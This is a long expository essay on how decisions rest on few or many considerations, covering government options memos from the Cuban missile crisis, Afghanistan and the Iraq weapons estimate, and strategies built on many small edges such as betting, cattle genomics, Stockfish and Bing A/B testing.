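A direct test would compare the option a person chose with the one they would have chosen if they had considered everything they care about. Researchers would find out which attributes the person used, show them a fuller list, ask how much each attribute should count, and score the options on the full list. If the chosen option still scored highest, the decision did come down to the few attributes the person used, at least for that set of options. Otherwise, the person considered only a few attributes even though the best choice depended on others too.

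In the airport example, a minister who ignored either journey time or cost, and kept the earlier weights on the other two attributes in proportion, would still choose Ridge. A minister who ignored noise would choose Heath and lose 9% of the best value. Attending to two attributes is therefore enough in this example only if one of them is noise.

The same scores can show how much weight ignored attributes need before they matter. Suppose the attributes a person used put one option ahead by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let u be the share of the total weight that the ignored attributes should have, and d the rival's average lead on them. The rival is better overall if

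ud > (1 − u)L

Ridge leads Heath by about 0.06 on the attributes considered. If the ignored attributes should carry 5% of the weight, they can't reverse the choice, because Heath would need to lead on them by about 1.2 on a scale that ends at 1. If they should carry 20%, a lead of 0.25 is enough, and if they should carry half, as Bond and colleagues' results suggest they might, a lead of 0.06 is enough.

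Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that people tend to give similar weights to all the objectives they are shown. With the full list, this would inflate the weights of attributes that a person had ignored for good reason, and the test would overcount reversals.

Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease comes close to this test for predictions. Predicting well required more of the recorded information than the doctors managed to use. In contrast, two facts were enough for the bail score of Jung and colleagues.

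Dhami's study of courts also partly tests whether the few cues judges used stood in for the many facts they left out. Relying on police and prosecution decisions would be a reasonable shortcut if those decisions reflected the facts of the case, but Dhami found no significant relationship between them and the characteristics of the cases. As Beckstead stresses, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cues did not stand in for those facts.

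For personal preferences, the clearest evidence comes from Slovic's *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, in which people chose between pairs of options that they themselves valued equally. If only overall value had mattered, they should have chosen more or less at random. Instead, they consistently took the option that was better on the more important attribute. Slovic's explanation is that people choose in ways they can easily justify to themselves and others. Each of them could have said that the choice came down to one attribute, although by their own valuation the other attributes exactly balanced it.

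The Swiss wastewater study scored real options with and without some of their attributes, and the best option rarely changed. But people who overlook an objective have not first checked, as the analysts in that study did, that leaving it out is harmless.

Researchers can also detect limited attention by changing how easily people can use a fact while keeping the options the same. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of supermarket shoppers by Edward Russo and others. Shoppers' choices hardly changed when the shop put the price per unit on the shelf below each product, but shoppers began to buy cheaper products when it listed all the unit prices together in order of cost.

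## Options memos and intelligence briefings in government and companies

Staff who write papers for presidents and company boards influence the choice by deciding which options and doubts to include, as well as what order to list them in. In a few cases, governments have released both the short paper and much of the material behind it, so investigators could check what the short paper had left out.

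### How a large question becomes a short paper

An options memo usually starts with a question from a leader. A staff member or working group writes the first draft, often with a recommendation. Officials from departments with a stake in the matter then "clear" the draft, which means they accept the wording or ask for changes. The final version may end with a line beside each option for the leader to initial.

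The committees that manage this work have changed with each American president. VQR, an American quarterly, traces them from Eisenhower's Planning Board to Nixon's expanded National Security Council and says they all had the same purpose, which was to relate the parts to the whole and provide some coordination.

Intelligence agencies follow a more formal procedure for a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgment on a question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual steps:

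1. The White House, Congress or a military commander requests an estimate, and officials write down the questions it should answer.
2. A senior specialist, called a national intelligence officer, manages the drafting.
3. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and meet to agree on the text. An agency that can't persuade the others can add a dissenting footnote.
4. Other specialists review the text, and the heads of the agencies approve it, typically on the day they receive it.

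This typically takes three to six months. Agencies also publish their own papers with fewer checks. The manager who approves such a paper often hasn't read the raw reports behind it. One analyst's views can reach the president before any equally knowledgeable analyst has reviewed them.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers soon produced many proposals. The State Department's *October 1962*, a list of documents from the crisis, includes a paper of questions by Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, a proposal by Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, and notes from a meeting of military chiefs that covered five possible courses of action. By October 20, the advisers had reduced the choice to two written drafts. One proposed a naval blockade to keep out more missiles, followed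 by negotiations to remove those already there. The other proposed an air strike.

Minutes of the National Security Council (1962) record that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who favoured the blockade, listed three disadvantages of it that afternoon. It would be slow and cause political trouble at home, and it might make the United States look weaker. He also listed four advantages. It would upset allies least, avoid a surprise attack, suit the country's position as leader of the free world, and be less likely to provoke a Soviet response that led to general war.

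General Maxwell Taylor argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. McNamara replied that a strike would destroy at most two thirds of them and kill several thousand Russians. Kennedy worried about Latin American opinion, a Soviet blockade of Berlin, and fifty missiles being operational by mid-December. But most of the argument was about how surely each course would remove the missiles and how likely it was to start a wider war. This supports the claim that a few attributes separate the leading options, even in a decision of enormous consequence.

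Kennedy revised the drafts rather than simply picking one. His brother Robert, the attorney general, suggested starting with a blockade and striking only if work on the missiles continued. Kennedy agreed to the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike within days. He reasoned that the government would know by Monday or Tuesday whether the work had stopped, and could then make a better choice about what to do next. In decision analysis terms, he valued the information he would gain by waiting. He also limited the planned strike to the missiles and their sites, although Taylor wanted to destroy Soviet aircraft as well. Kennedy could redesign the options because he spent over two and a half hours questioning the people who had proposed them.

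Some of the most important facts were missing from the discussion. McNamara put the number of Soviet personnel in Cuba at 6,000 to 8,000, and John McCone, the CIA director, acknowledged that nobody knew whether nuclear warheads had arrived. Historians later learned that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were there, with short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. McNamara thought a strike would probably lead to an invasion, so the case for the blockade was stronger than anyone in the room knew. The short list of considerations led to a good choice partly by luck, because the missing facts could have favored a different one.

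The official reasons for a decision can also differ from the reasons that produced it. On October 22, after the course had been set, Kennedy said that a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, contained the best argument for doing nothing. According to the National Security Council minutes, he then asked for "strong arguments to explain why we have to act as we are acting". Secretary of State Dean Rusk found it comforting that Macmillan had not thought of anything new. This is some evidence that the Americans had not missed an obvious option, but Macmillan had little time to think and a background much like theirs.

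### The 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan

Kennedy could choose between two different kinds of action, but in 2009 President Barack Obama complained that his military advisers would not give him a real choice about the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander there, had asked for more troops in August. According to The Washington Times (2009), the usual figure given for the request was 40,000 troops, but the request reportedly included an option for 80,000. The Intercept (2021) reports that the generals sought 40,000 to 85,000. The troops would protect the population in more of the country and gain time to train Afghan forces. Vice President Joe Biden wanted to limit that strategy to areas that American or allied forces already controlled.

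*Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) describes how Obama spent two months asking for a range of options that would limit American involvement and offer a way out. But his three top military advisers kept pressing for 40,000 more troops and a larger mission with no clear end. Obama later told aides that the military had been "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted".

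A review of Woodward's *Obama's Wars* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describes Obama's choice in Afghanistan as basically between two military options that differed only in troop numbers. Obama also wanted to choose how large the mission should be and when it should end. A memo could have compared the troop options accurately on cost, risk and speed and still left out the tradeoff he cared about most, because the options hardly differed on it.

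Obama eventually drafted the policy himself. He sent 30,000 troops and set July 2011 for the first withdrawals, according to O'Donnell's *Obama's Wars*, another review of the book. The generals had asked for more troops and had not offered a withdrawal date. A leader who knows what is missing from the options can therefore add it, but Obama still chose a plan close to the military's request.

For *Obama's Wars*, Woodward (2010) relied on interviews with participants, including an on-the-record interview of an hour and a quarter with Obama, so the account may favour the president's view. The generals may also have honestly believed that no smaller force could succeed, in which case a narrow list of options was their best advice. A reader who sees only the list cannot easily tell honest advice from an attempt to force a decision.

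### Steering by the choice of options

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, joked that officials would ask a president to choose between nuclear war, the present policy and surrender. The officials' preferred course sits between two that nobody could accept. Leslie Gelb and Morton Halperin, both former Pentagon officials, described the same habit in the 1970s.

In the airport example, a planner who wanted Ridge could compare it only with a site that costs £15 billion and another that exposes 200,000 people to loud noise. Ridge would come first under almost any sensible weights, so a sensitivity analysis would show that the recommendation was very stable. Every number in the memo could be accurate, but the memo would omit Heath, which is better for a minister who cares less about noise. Stability under different weights is therefore poor evidence for a plan if the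 planner also chose the alternatives.

The minister could protect against this by asking for the best plan that someone with different priorities would propose. That requires time and someone able to develop it.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The paper was supposed to establish the facts on which Congress would decide whether to authorize war with Iraq, and it offered no options. Senators requested it in September 2002. The officers in charge circulated a draft on September 23, met the agencies' analysts for a day on September 25, and had a printed estimate on October 1. They skipped the usual peer review and the panel of outside experts. A senior official told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus" for the estimate.

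The estimate was about 90 pages long, nearly twice the average, and included a short section of key judgments. Almost all of its main conclusions were wrong. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles. The WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, carried out a second investigation. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) examined how the agencies had made these errors and passed them on to policymakers.

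The key judgments left out some of the doubts in the body of the estimate. One stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that it would have been more accurate to begin with "we assess", which would have reflected the caveats in the text. The key judgments also gave 500 tons as the upper limit for Iraq's chemical stockpile. A footnote in the body explained that the analysts had based this limit partly on how much Iraq could deliver and how much it had held in 1991, but the key judgments didn't refer to the footnote. The estimate stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before it mentioned, on page 13, that the agencies knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

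More doubts disappeared when officials turned the secret key judgments into a public paper. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two versions.

| Subject | Secret key judgments | Public paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500, with "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
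| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees that they are for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, but the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |

These changes could have been made without any intent to mislead. The officer in charge of the public paper had advised its drafter to avoid the word "we", because it was unclear who the official author would be. He called this a "non-substantive suggestion" and thought the heading "key judgments" would make the meaning clear, but removing two words turned a judgment into a statement of fact. Officials also had a reason to hide which agencies disagreed about the tubes. If Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes could be for rockets, it could use that explanation as a cover story.

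### A majority without a shared reason

Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Without the tubes, these two agencies would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had the most nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for rockets but reached the same conclusion from the other evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the argument from the tubes and the argument from the other evidence.

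| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough by itself? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | No |

Three of these four agencies supported the conclusion, but neither argument for it had a majority. The agencies split evenly on the tubes, and three of them rejected the other argument. As the WMD Commission pointed out, the phrase "most agencies believe" hid this conflict. The key judgments mentioned the Energy Department's position in brackets, so a careful reader could have noticed the conflict, but only by working out what that position implied. When several experts approve a plan, a reviewer should therefore also ask whether their reasons are compatible.

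A discovery from 1996 could have greatly changed the argument. International inspectors had found more than 66,000 tubes that Iraq said it used for rockets, of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those it was now trying to buy. The estimate mentioned tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" in a text box. The Italian rocket that Iraq was copying also used matching tubes, but the Army analyst whose agency had judged the new tubes unsuitable for rockets told the Senate committee that he had not known that rocket's specifications. After the invasion, investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

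### Daily briefs and repeated claims

The president and a few senior officials also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles. The White House refused to let the Senate committee see the relevant ones. The WMD Commission saw a limited selection and found the articles "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. The headlines were sometimes more alarming than the articles, and some articles attributed information to several sources when it came mainly from one. The White House (2005) later cited these criticisms to answer a newspaper's suggestion that the president had received better intelligence than Congress.

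Suppose a single source's report doubles the odds that Iraq has a certain weapon. Someone who started at even odds should then be about 67% sure, however many articles repeat the report. A reader who mistook five articles repeating it for five independent reports would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and be about 97% sure. Officials' questions could add to the repetition, because the answers often went out as further briefs. UPI (2005) quotes Robb explaining that senior officials read the brief to learn what would drive the president's schedule, so one person's interest in a subject could make it seem important to everyone else.

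Short papers sometimes disclosed disagreement. The CIA repeatedly told senior policymakers that agencies disagreed about the tubes. But it also told them that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story", which gave them a reason to dismiss the doubt.

Uncertainty also got lost when analysts built one judgment on another, which the Senate committee called "layering". Analysts saw signs of unusual activity at an Iraqi site and judged that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They inferred that it must have made some recently, and then raised their estimate of the stockpile. If each of three such steps has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 51%. A summary that gives only the last step, with 80% confidence, overstates what the analysts know.

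### How much a fuller summary would have helped

Restoring every lost caveat might not have changed many readers' minds. Most of the analysts interviewed by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their main judgments. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental errors. Its main criticism was that most of the key judgments overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. Someone who checked the key judgments against all 90 pages would have noticed the missing caveats, but not how weak the reports were.

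To find that out, the committee's staff spent a year on the review, requested over 30,000 pages beyond the roughly 15,000 that the agencies first supplied, and interviewed more than 200 people. A president or senator with a few days to decide could not have repeated that review.

Even a complete check of the reports might have missed the right hypothesis. The WMD Commission noted that weapons specialists were unlikely to ask whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, was bluffing or had suspended his programmes. It doubted that considering Iraq's politics would have changed the conclusion, since the regional experts held similar assumptions. But a summary that included these possibilities would at least have let readers test the evidence against them.

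American intelligence agencies have since adopted rules that address several of the faults in the Iraq estimate. By 2005, they had to verify the reliability of their own sources for each national estimate. A 2015 directive on analytic standards requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also defines words such as "likely" as ranges of probability, in this case 55% to 80%. However, a clear statement of confidence is useful only if the analysts' confidence is justified.

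### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a broader remedy, called multiple advocacy, in which officials with different views argue for different options before the leader. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) gives the leader three duties: to make sure that the range of interesting options has advocates, to compensate for differences in their resources, and to correct faults in the process before they affect the choice. The leader has to manage the debate actively because otherwise the department with the most staff, information or access may win with a poor argument.

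The missile crisis came fairly close to this ideal, with capable people behind each draft and a president who questioned both sides. In 2009 a smaller mission had an advocate, but the military had far more planners. In preparing the Iraq estimate, the Energy Department had the most relevant expertise but was only one voice among many. A CIA official complained to the WMD Commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even on subjects one of them knew much better.

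Destler's reply to George, *Comment* (1972), discusses the method's limits and costs. Some drawbacks are easy to see, since arguments take time, more participants mean more chances of a leak, and officials who lose in front of colleagues may carry out the decision badly. A leader who dislikes open conflict may also avoid it by deciding with a few trusted people. The method also misses options that nobody has thought of, because an option needs an advocate to get a hearing.

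*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, describes two opposite dangers for a president: too much conformity among advisers and destructive conflict between them. It finds that devil's advocacy, arguing against the prevailing view, helps somewhat with conformity but is hard to put into practice. The Iraq estimate illustrates the difficulty, because nobody used the agencies' procedures for devil's advocacy or for "red teams", groups that challenge an analysis. The CIA did ask contractors to examine the tubes, but it supplied all their information, and they finished in a day without questioning the other agencies.

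### Decision papers in companies

Companies make similar choices more often, so researchers can compare many decisions instead of studying a few famous ones. Paul Nutt studied hundreds of decisions in businesses and public bodies. He found that managers commonly developed only one idea seriously, and that decisions tended to turn out better when managers had considered more. This supports the advice to ask for real alternatives, but it doesn't prove that the extra alternatives caused the better results. Managers with more time, money or skill may both consider more options and carry out their decisions better. Nutt also judged success partly by whether an organization adopted a decision and kept to it, which can happen even if a rejected option would have been better.

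Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in his letter to shareholders for 2017 that the company used six-page narrative memos instead of slides, and that people read them in silence at the start of a meeting. He thought a good memo might take a week or more to write. Full sentences make it harder to list points without explaining how they are connected, and the silent reading ensures that everyone has seen the same facts. But this is the company's own description, and Amazon's success doesn't show how its decisions would have turned out with slides or much longer memos.

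### Missing comparisons and shared experience

Leaders have long run governments and companies with short papers, which shows that the practice is workable but not how much better they might have done with an option that someone deleted from a draft. Investigators can rarely test a choice between options afterward, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered the air strike or Obama had chosen a smaller mission. They could measure the loss in the Iraq case only because the estimate made factual claims that they could later check.

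Short papers also depend on what their writers and readers have in common. When Robert Kennedy argued for a blockade first, he noted that it would avoid the "Pearl Harbor" aspect of a surprise attack. His brother, McNamara and Taylor had all served in the Second World War, so those two words were enough to remind them of a long argument about honour, law and public opinion. A planner without that shared experience would have to realize that the argument mattered to the reader, and then explain it at length.

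## Strategies that succeed through many small advantages

The case for blockading Cuba rested on a handful of arguments, so a one-page memo could explain it. Some strategies can't be explained this way because they work through the combined effect of thousands of small advantages, and removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

### Ten thousand small bets

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit on each bet at even odds and wins 50.75% of the time. The average gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925, or 0.015 units, and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. After 100 bets, the bettor is only slightly more likely than not to be ahead. After 10,000 independent bets, the expected gain is 150 units and the standard deviation of the total gain is only 100, because it grows with the square root of the number of bets. The chance of a profit is then about 93%.

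Dropping ten winning bets would only reduce a profit of 150 units to 140, so no ten bets explain this result. A reviewer could easily understand that the strategy makes many slightly favourable bets. But each bet may be favourable for a different reason, so checking the claim could mean checking thousands of reasons.

Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about the trading firm Renaissance Technologies quotes one of its leaders, Robert Mercer, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. Renaissance doesn't publish its trades, so outsiders can't check the figure.

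In 1989 Richard Grinold gave a general rule for such strategies, known as the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is an investor's average return above a benchmark, divided by the variability of that extra return. Skill is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the outcomes. Multiplying the bettor's skill of 0.015 by 100, the square root of the 10,000 bets, gives a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the bettor's average gain of 150 by its variability of 100 gives the same result. An investor with ten times the skill, who was right 57.5% of the time, could reach the same ratio with 100 bets. A patient reviewer might read the reasons for 100 bets, but not for 10,000.

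The rule depends heavily on the bets being independent. As FE Training's *Fundamental Law of Active Management* notes, correlated bets reduce the effective number. If every pair of N bets has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent bets. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 bets are worth about 99, and the chance of a profit falls from 93% to 56%. Looking at any two of the bets would hardly reveal the problem. Something like this may have happened in August 2007, when several quantitative funds lost heavily within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against other funds with similar holdings.

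When the bets are close to independent, the results can be very steady. The trading firm Virtu Financial reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. A firm with the bettor's edge would need to make about 44,000 independent bets a day to lose that rarely.

### Breeding cattle with thousands of genetic effects

Dairy breeders want to know how much milk a bull's daughters will give before he has any daughters. In 2001 Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Michael Goddard proposed a method called genomic selection, which estimates this from the bull's DNA. American breeders have had official genomic ratings since 2009.

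The rating is a weighted sum. Each cue is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of one genetic variant that the animal carries, and each weight is the estimated effect of a copy. A common test measures about 50,000 variants. Geneticists estimate the effects using animals for which they already have records, either the animals' own or their daughters', and shrink the estimates towards zero, much as ridge regression does. Cattle tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the estimate for any one variant is unreliable, but the weighted sum can still predict well.

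A simplified example shows how small effects add up to a large difference. Suppose 10,000 independent variants affect milk yield, each copy of the better version adds 10 kilograms a year, and the better version makes up half of all copies in the herd. An average cow carries 10,000 better copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71 copies, or 710 kilograms of milk. A cow with 10,150 better copies, or 50.75%, gives 1,500 kilograms more than average, which puts her ahead of about 98% of the herd. Her ten most helpful variants contribute at most 100 kilograms of the extra milk.

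Real genetic effects vary in size. The gene DGAT1, for instance, has a large effect on the fat content of milk. But most of the variation in milk yield comes from a great many small effects, and breeders have succeeded by adding these up to choose which animals to breed. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that yearly genetic gains in the yield of American Holsteins had risen by 50% to 100% under genomic selection. This was in large part because breeders no longer had to wait years for a bull's daughters to produce milk before using him widely.

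### How Stockfish stopped using hand-written chess knowledge

A chess engine looks ahead through millions of positions and needs a quick way to judge each one. For years Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, used a formula based on chess concepts such as king safety. Experts had written the formula by hand and tuned it through test games, and a strong player could read it and disagree with it.

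In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that took only basic facts about the position as inputs and learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the new version won 24,193 games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points stronger can expect to score

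1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 93 points means a score of 63%. By January 2021 the network had about 10.5 million adjustable numbers, as cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes.

The developers kept the hand-written formula for almost three more years, partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new inputs to the network. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the formula's deletion in 2023, this never happened. The formula made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and removing it weakened the engine by around 2 Elo points. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* estimates that by then an engine relying on the formula alone was about 250 points weaker than one using the network, which means its expected score against the stronger engine was only 19%.

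Stockfish still uses some human concepts. Version 18 gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19, released in September 2026, added information about pairs of pawns. People chose these inputs, but the network learned how much they matter from what the Stockfish developers describe as hundreds of billions of training positions. Version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Earlier in 2026, the engine won its 19th title in the main computer championship, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*.

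Many of the improvements are as small as the bettor's edge. Stockfish's *Releases* (2026) describes a change that doubled the size of one layer of the network. In 189,184 fast games, the new version won only 14 more than it lost, and the change failed the test. In 37,902 slower games, it won 9,833 and lost 9,509, and the change passed. Its score in the slower games was 50.4%, a gain of about 3 Elo points. It would take around 15 such gains to match the improvement from version 18 to version 19. The developers had a sensible reason to try the change, since earlier work had made the larger layer practical, but they accepted it because it won more games.

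Asking an engine to show its alternatives also weakens its play. By default, it looks only for the best move. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that, given the same time, the engine played 97 points weaker when it had to find the best two moves and 235 points weaker when it had to find the best five. The 235-point loss is nearly as large as the loss from going back to the hand-written formula. More computing time can make up for the loss, so a planner that has to show a reviewer real alternatives will probably need more time or search less deeply.

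### Bing's few large gains

The history of Stockfish also contains one very large gain. In a set of fast test games, the four releases from version 8 to version 11 added 231 points in total, and version 12, which introduced the network, added 174. That one release provided more than a quarter of the improvement from version 7 to version 15. Other strategies that seem to succeed through many small gains may also owe most of their success to a few changes.

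Microsoft has good data on this because it tests changes to its Bing search engine by showing each one to some users and not to others. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,466 of these tests, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change was 0.001%, and the middle half of the results covered a range of 0.036 percentage points. But the best idea improved the measure by 1.5%, and Microsoft's staff valued each 1% at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

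The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), found that Bing gained more from rare, unpredictable successes than from typical ideas. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. If the effects had followed a normal distribution around zero, the top 2% would have produced about 12%.

This is evidence against the view of ten thousand equal bets. In a sample of that size, a reviewer could learn where three quarters of the gains came from by reading about 30 ideas. But this was possible only after the tests. Bing's engineers found it very hard to predict which ideas would work, so the company had to test them all to find those 30.

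The small gains are also less certain than they look. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, note that winning ideas are a mix of good ideas and lucky ones. Their figures imply that when a typical Bing test measures a gain of 0.054%, the best estimate of the true gain is only 0.01%, and when it measures 0.081%, the best estimate is 0.05%. A planner who added up hundreds of small measured gains without this correction would greatly overestimate the total.

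Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the Bing results to newer products or to fields such as poverty relief, though they also cite evidence of similar patterns at Facebook and eBay. Whether success comes from many small gains or a few large ones depends on how steeply the gains fall off from the largest to the smallest, as it does with the weights of attributes. Holstein milk yield and Bing's success rate seem to be near opposite extremes.

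### Whether economic data favour a few predictors

Economists disagree about a similar question in forecasting, which is whether to use a few predictors (a sparse model) or many (a dense model). *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) compares the two without assuming in advance which is right. In its model, each predictor has a probability q of mattering, and the effects of those that matter follow a normal distribution. If the q estimated from the data is low, a few predictors are enough.

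In data from macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance, Giannone and colleagues found that the evidence usually supported a wide range of models, many of them with a lot of predictors, rather than one short list of predictors. They therefore called the apparent simplicity of economic data an "illusion of sparsity".

Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the result depends on the model's assumptions about effect sizes. Under other reasonable assumptions, the same data gave a different estimate of how many predictors mattered.

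Correlated predictors are one reason such disputes are hard to settle. Suppose there are ten predictors, each pair has a correlation of 0.9, and the best forecast is their average. Any one of them then explains 91% of the variance in that forecast. A model with one predictor will perform almost as well as a model with all ten, and a small sample can't show which is right. A planner could honestly give two reviewers different short lists of reasons for the same forecast.

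### The dispute over very large models of stock returns

In 2024 Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou reported that models with thousands of adjustable weights predicted the American stock market better than small models, even when trained on only twelve months of returns. They called this the "virtue of complexity".

The models started from about fifteen economic indicators, such as interest rates and dividend yields. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) describes how to expand such a list. The computer draws random weights, uses them to compute a weighted sum of the indicators, and takes the sine and cosine of that sum. It repeats this thousands of times, and each result becomes a new predictor, called a random feature. A regression that shrinks its coefficients then combines all the features into a forecast.

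Although this sounds like a strategy with thousands of reasons, the mathematics is simpler. With twelve months of data, the forecast from such a regression always works out as

forecast = a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + … + a₁₂R₁₂

where each R is one month's past return. The weight a on each month depends on how similar that month's indicators are to today's and to those of the other months. With very many features, the similarity of two months approaches

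exp(−ψ²d²/2)

where d is the distance between their indicators and ψ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Extra features only bring the calculation closer to this fixed formula, which is why their benefit runs out. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) puts the limit at about ten features per observation in theory and fifty in practice.

Stefan Nagel used this result to criticize the original claim in 2025. Over such a short period, the months most similar to the present are mostly recent, so the forecast is close to an average of recent returns. The forecast also weakens when the indicators are volatile. Nagel argued that the model had not learned this strategy, known as momentum, from the data. When he gave it artificial data in which losses tended to follow gains, it still followed momentum and did badly.

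Daniel Buncic objected to other choices, including leaving out the intercept, the part of a regression that represents the average return. Without an intercept, shrinking the weights pulls the forecast towards zero, even though stocks have on average earned more than safe investments. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* includes an intercept.

Kelly and Malamud have defended the broader argument that a larger model can more closely approximate the unknown relationship between the indicators and returns, if the researcher shrinks the weights enough. A poor forecast may also mean only that the model had too little data to learn from. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a minimum for the true predictability of returns. This minimum can be higher than any model's measured accuracy suggests.

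The disagreement continued through 2026. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) analyses what random-feature models can learn when every observation is drawn independently from the same process. Markets may not be that stable, so a relationship that held last year may have changed by the time an investor uses it. Critics have shown that the original result is weak evidence for complexity, but they have not shown that simple models are best.

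Whichever side is right, the number of weights in a model is a poor measure of the number of reasons behind its decisions. If Nagel is right, a reviewer could understand thousands of weights as a single bet that recent market behavior will continue.

### Judging a strategy by its results

A strategy can work for too many reasons to list even when people can judge its results on a few measures. An investor can look at profit and risk without reading the trades. A farmer can look at milk yield, fertility and health without knowing any genetics, and a chess player needs only wins, draws and losses. A few attributes can therefore be enough to tell the options apart, even though a few reasons mostly don't explain why these strategies succeed.

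Chess is the easiest case because an engine's developers can safely accept an evaluation that no one fully understands. The result of a game includes everything the developers care about, a test can run for 60,000 games, and a bad version harms nobody.

Small advantages are harder to detect with less data. The bettor with a 50.75% success rate would need to place about 17,000 bets before the expected lead over chance reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. A trading firm can produce that many results in a day, but the ministry will build only one airport and won't know for decades whether it chose well.

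A rare loss may not show up even in a long record. Suppose each of the bettor's 10,000 yearly bets also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 2,000 units. This lowers the expected yearly result from a gain of 150 units to a loss of 50. But the large loss occurs in fewer than one year in ten, and in the other years the record looks as good as before. A reviewer who judged the strategy by its profits would probably approve it for several years. To catch the problem, the reviewer would need to know what losses the bets risk, which requires some understanding of how the strategy works.

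### Small harms that add up

A strategy built from many small advantages may also contain many small harms. Fees are the simplest example. If each of the bettor's 10,000 bets costs 0.02 units in fees, the expected gain of 150 units becomes an expected loss of 50. Anyone who checks the final profit will notice this harm because it is in the same units as the benefit, but harm to something nobody is measuring is easier to miss.

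Dairy breeders made that mistake for much of the twentieth century. They selected mainly for milk yield, and their cows became less fertile because some of the genetic variants that increase yield also make it harder for a cow to conceive. No single variant did much damage. Breeders later added fertility and health to their ratings, which let them see the tradeoff with yield and weigh it.

A harm can also stay hidden because it is rare. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters, and his descendants greatly increased the world's milk production. He also carried a mutation that kills embryos with two copies. Heather Adams and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the mutation had caused about half a million lost pregnancies. If 5% of cattle carry such a mutation, only 0.25% of matings are between two carriers, and a quarter of those embryos die. The loss of about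 one pregnancy in 1,600 is far too rare for a farmer to notice.

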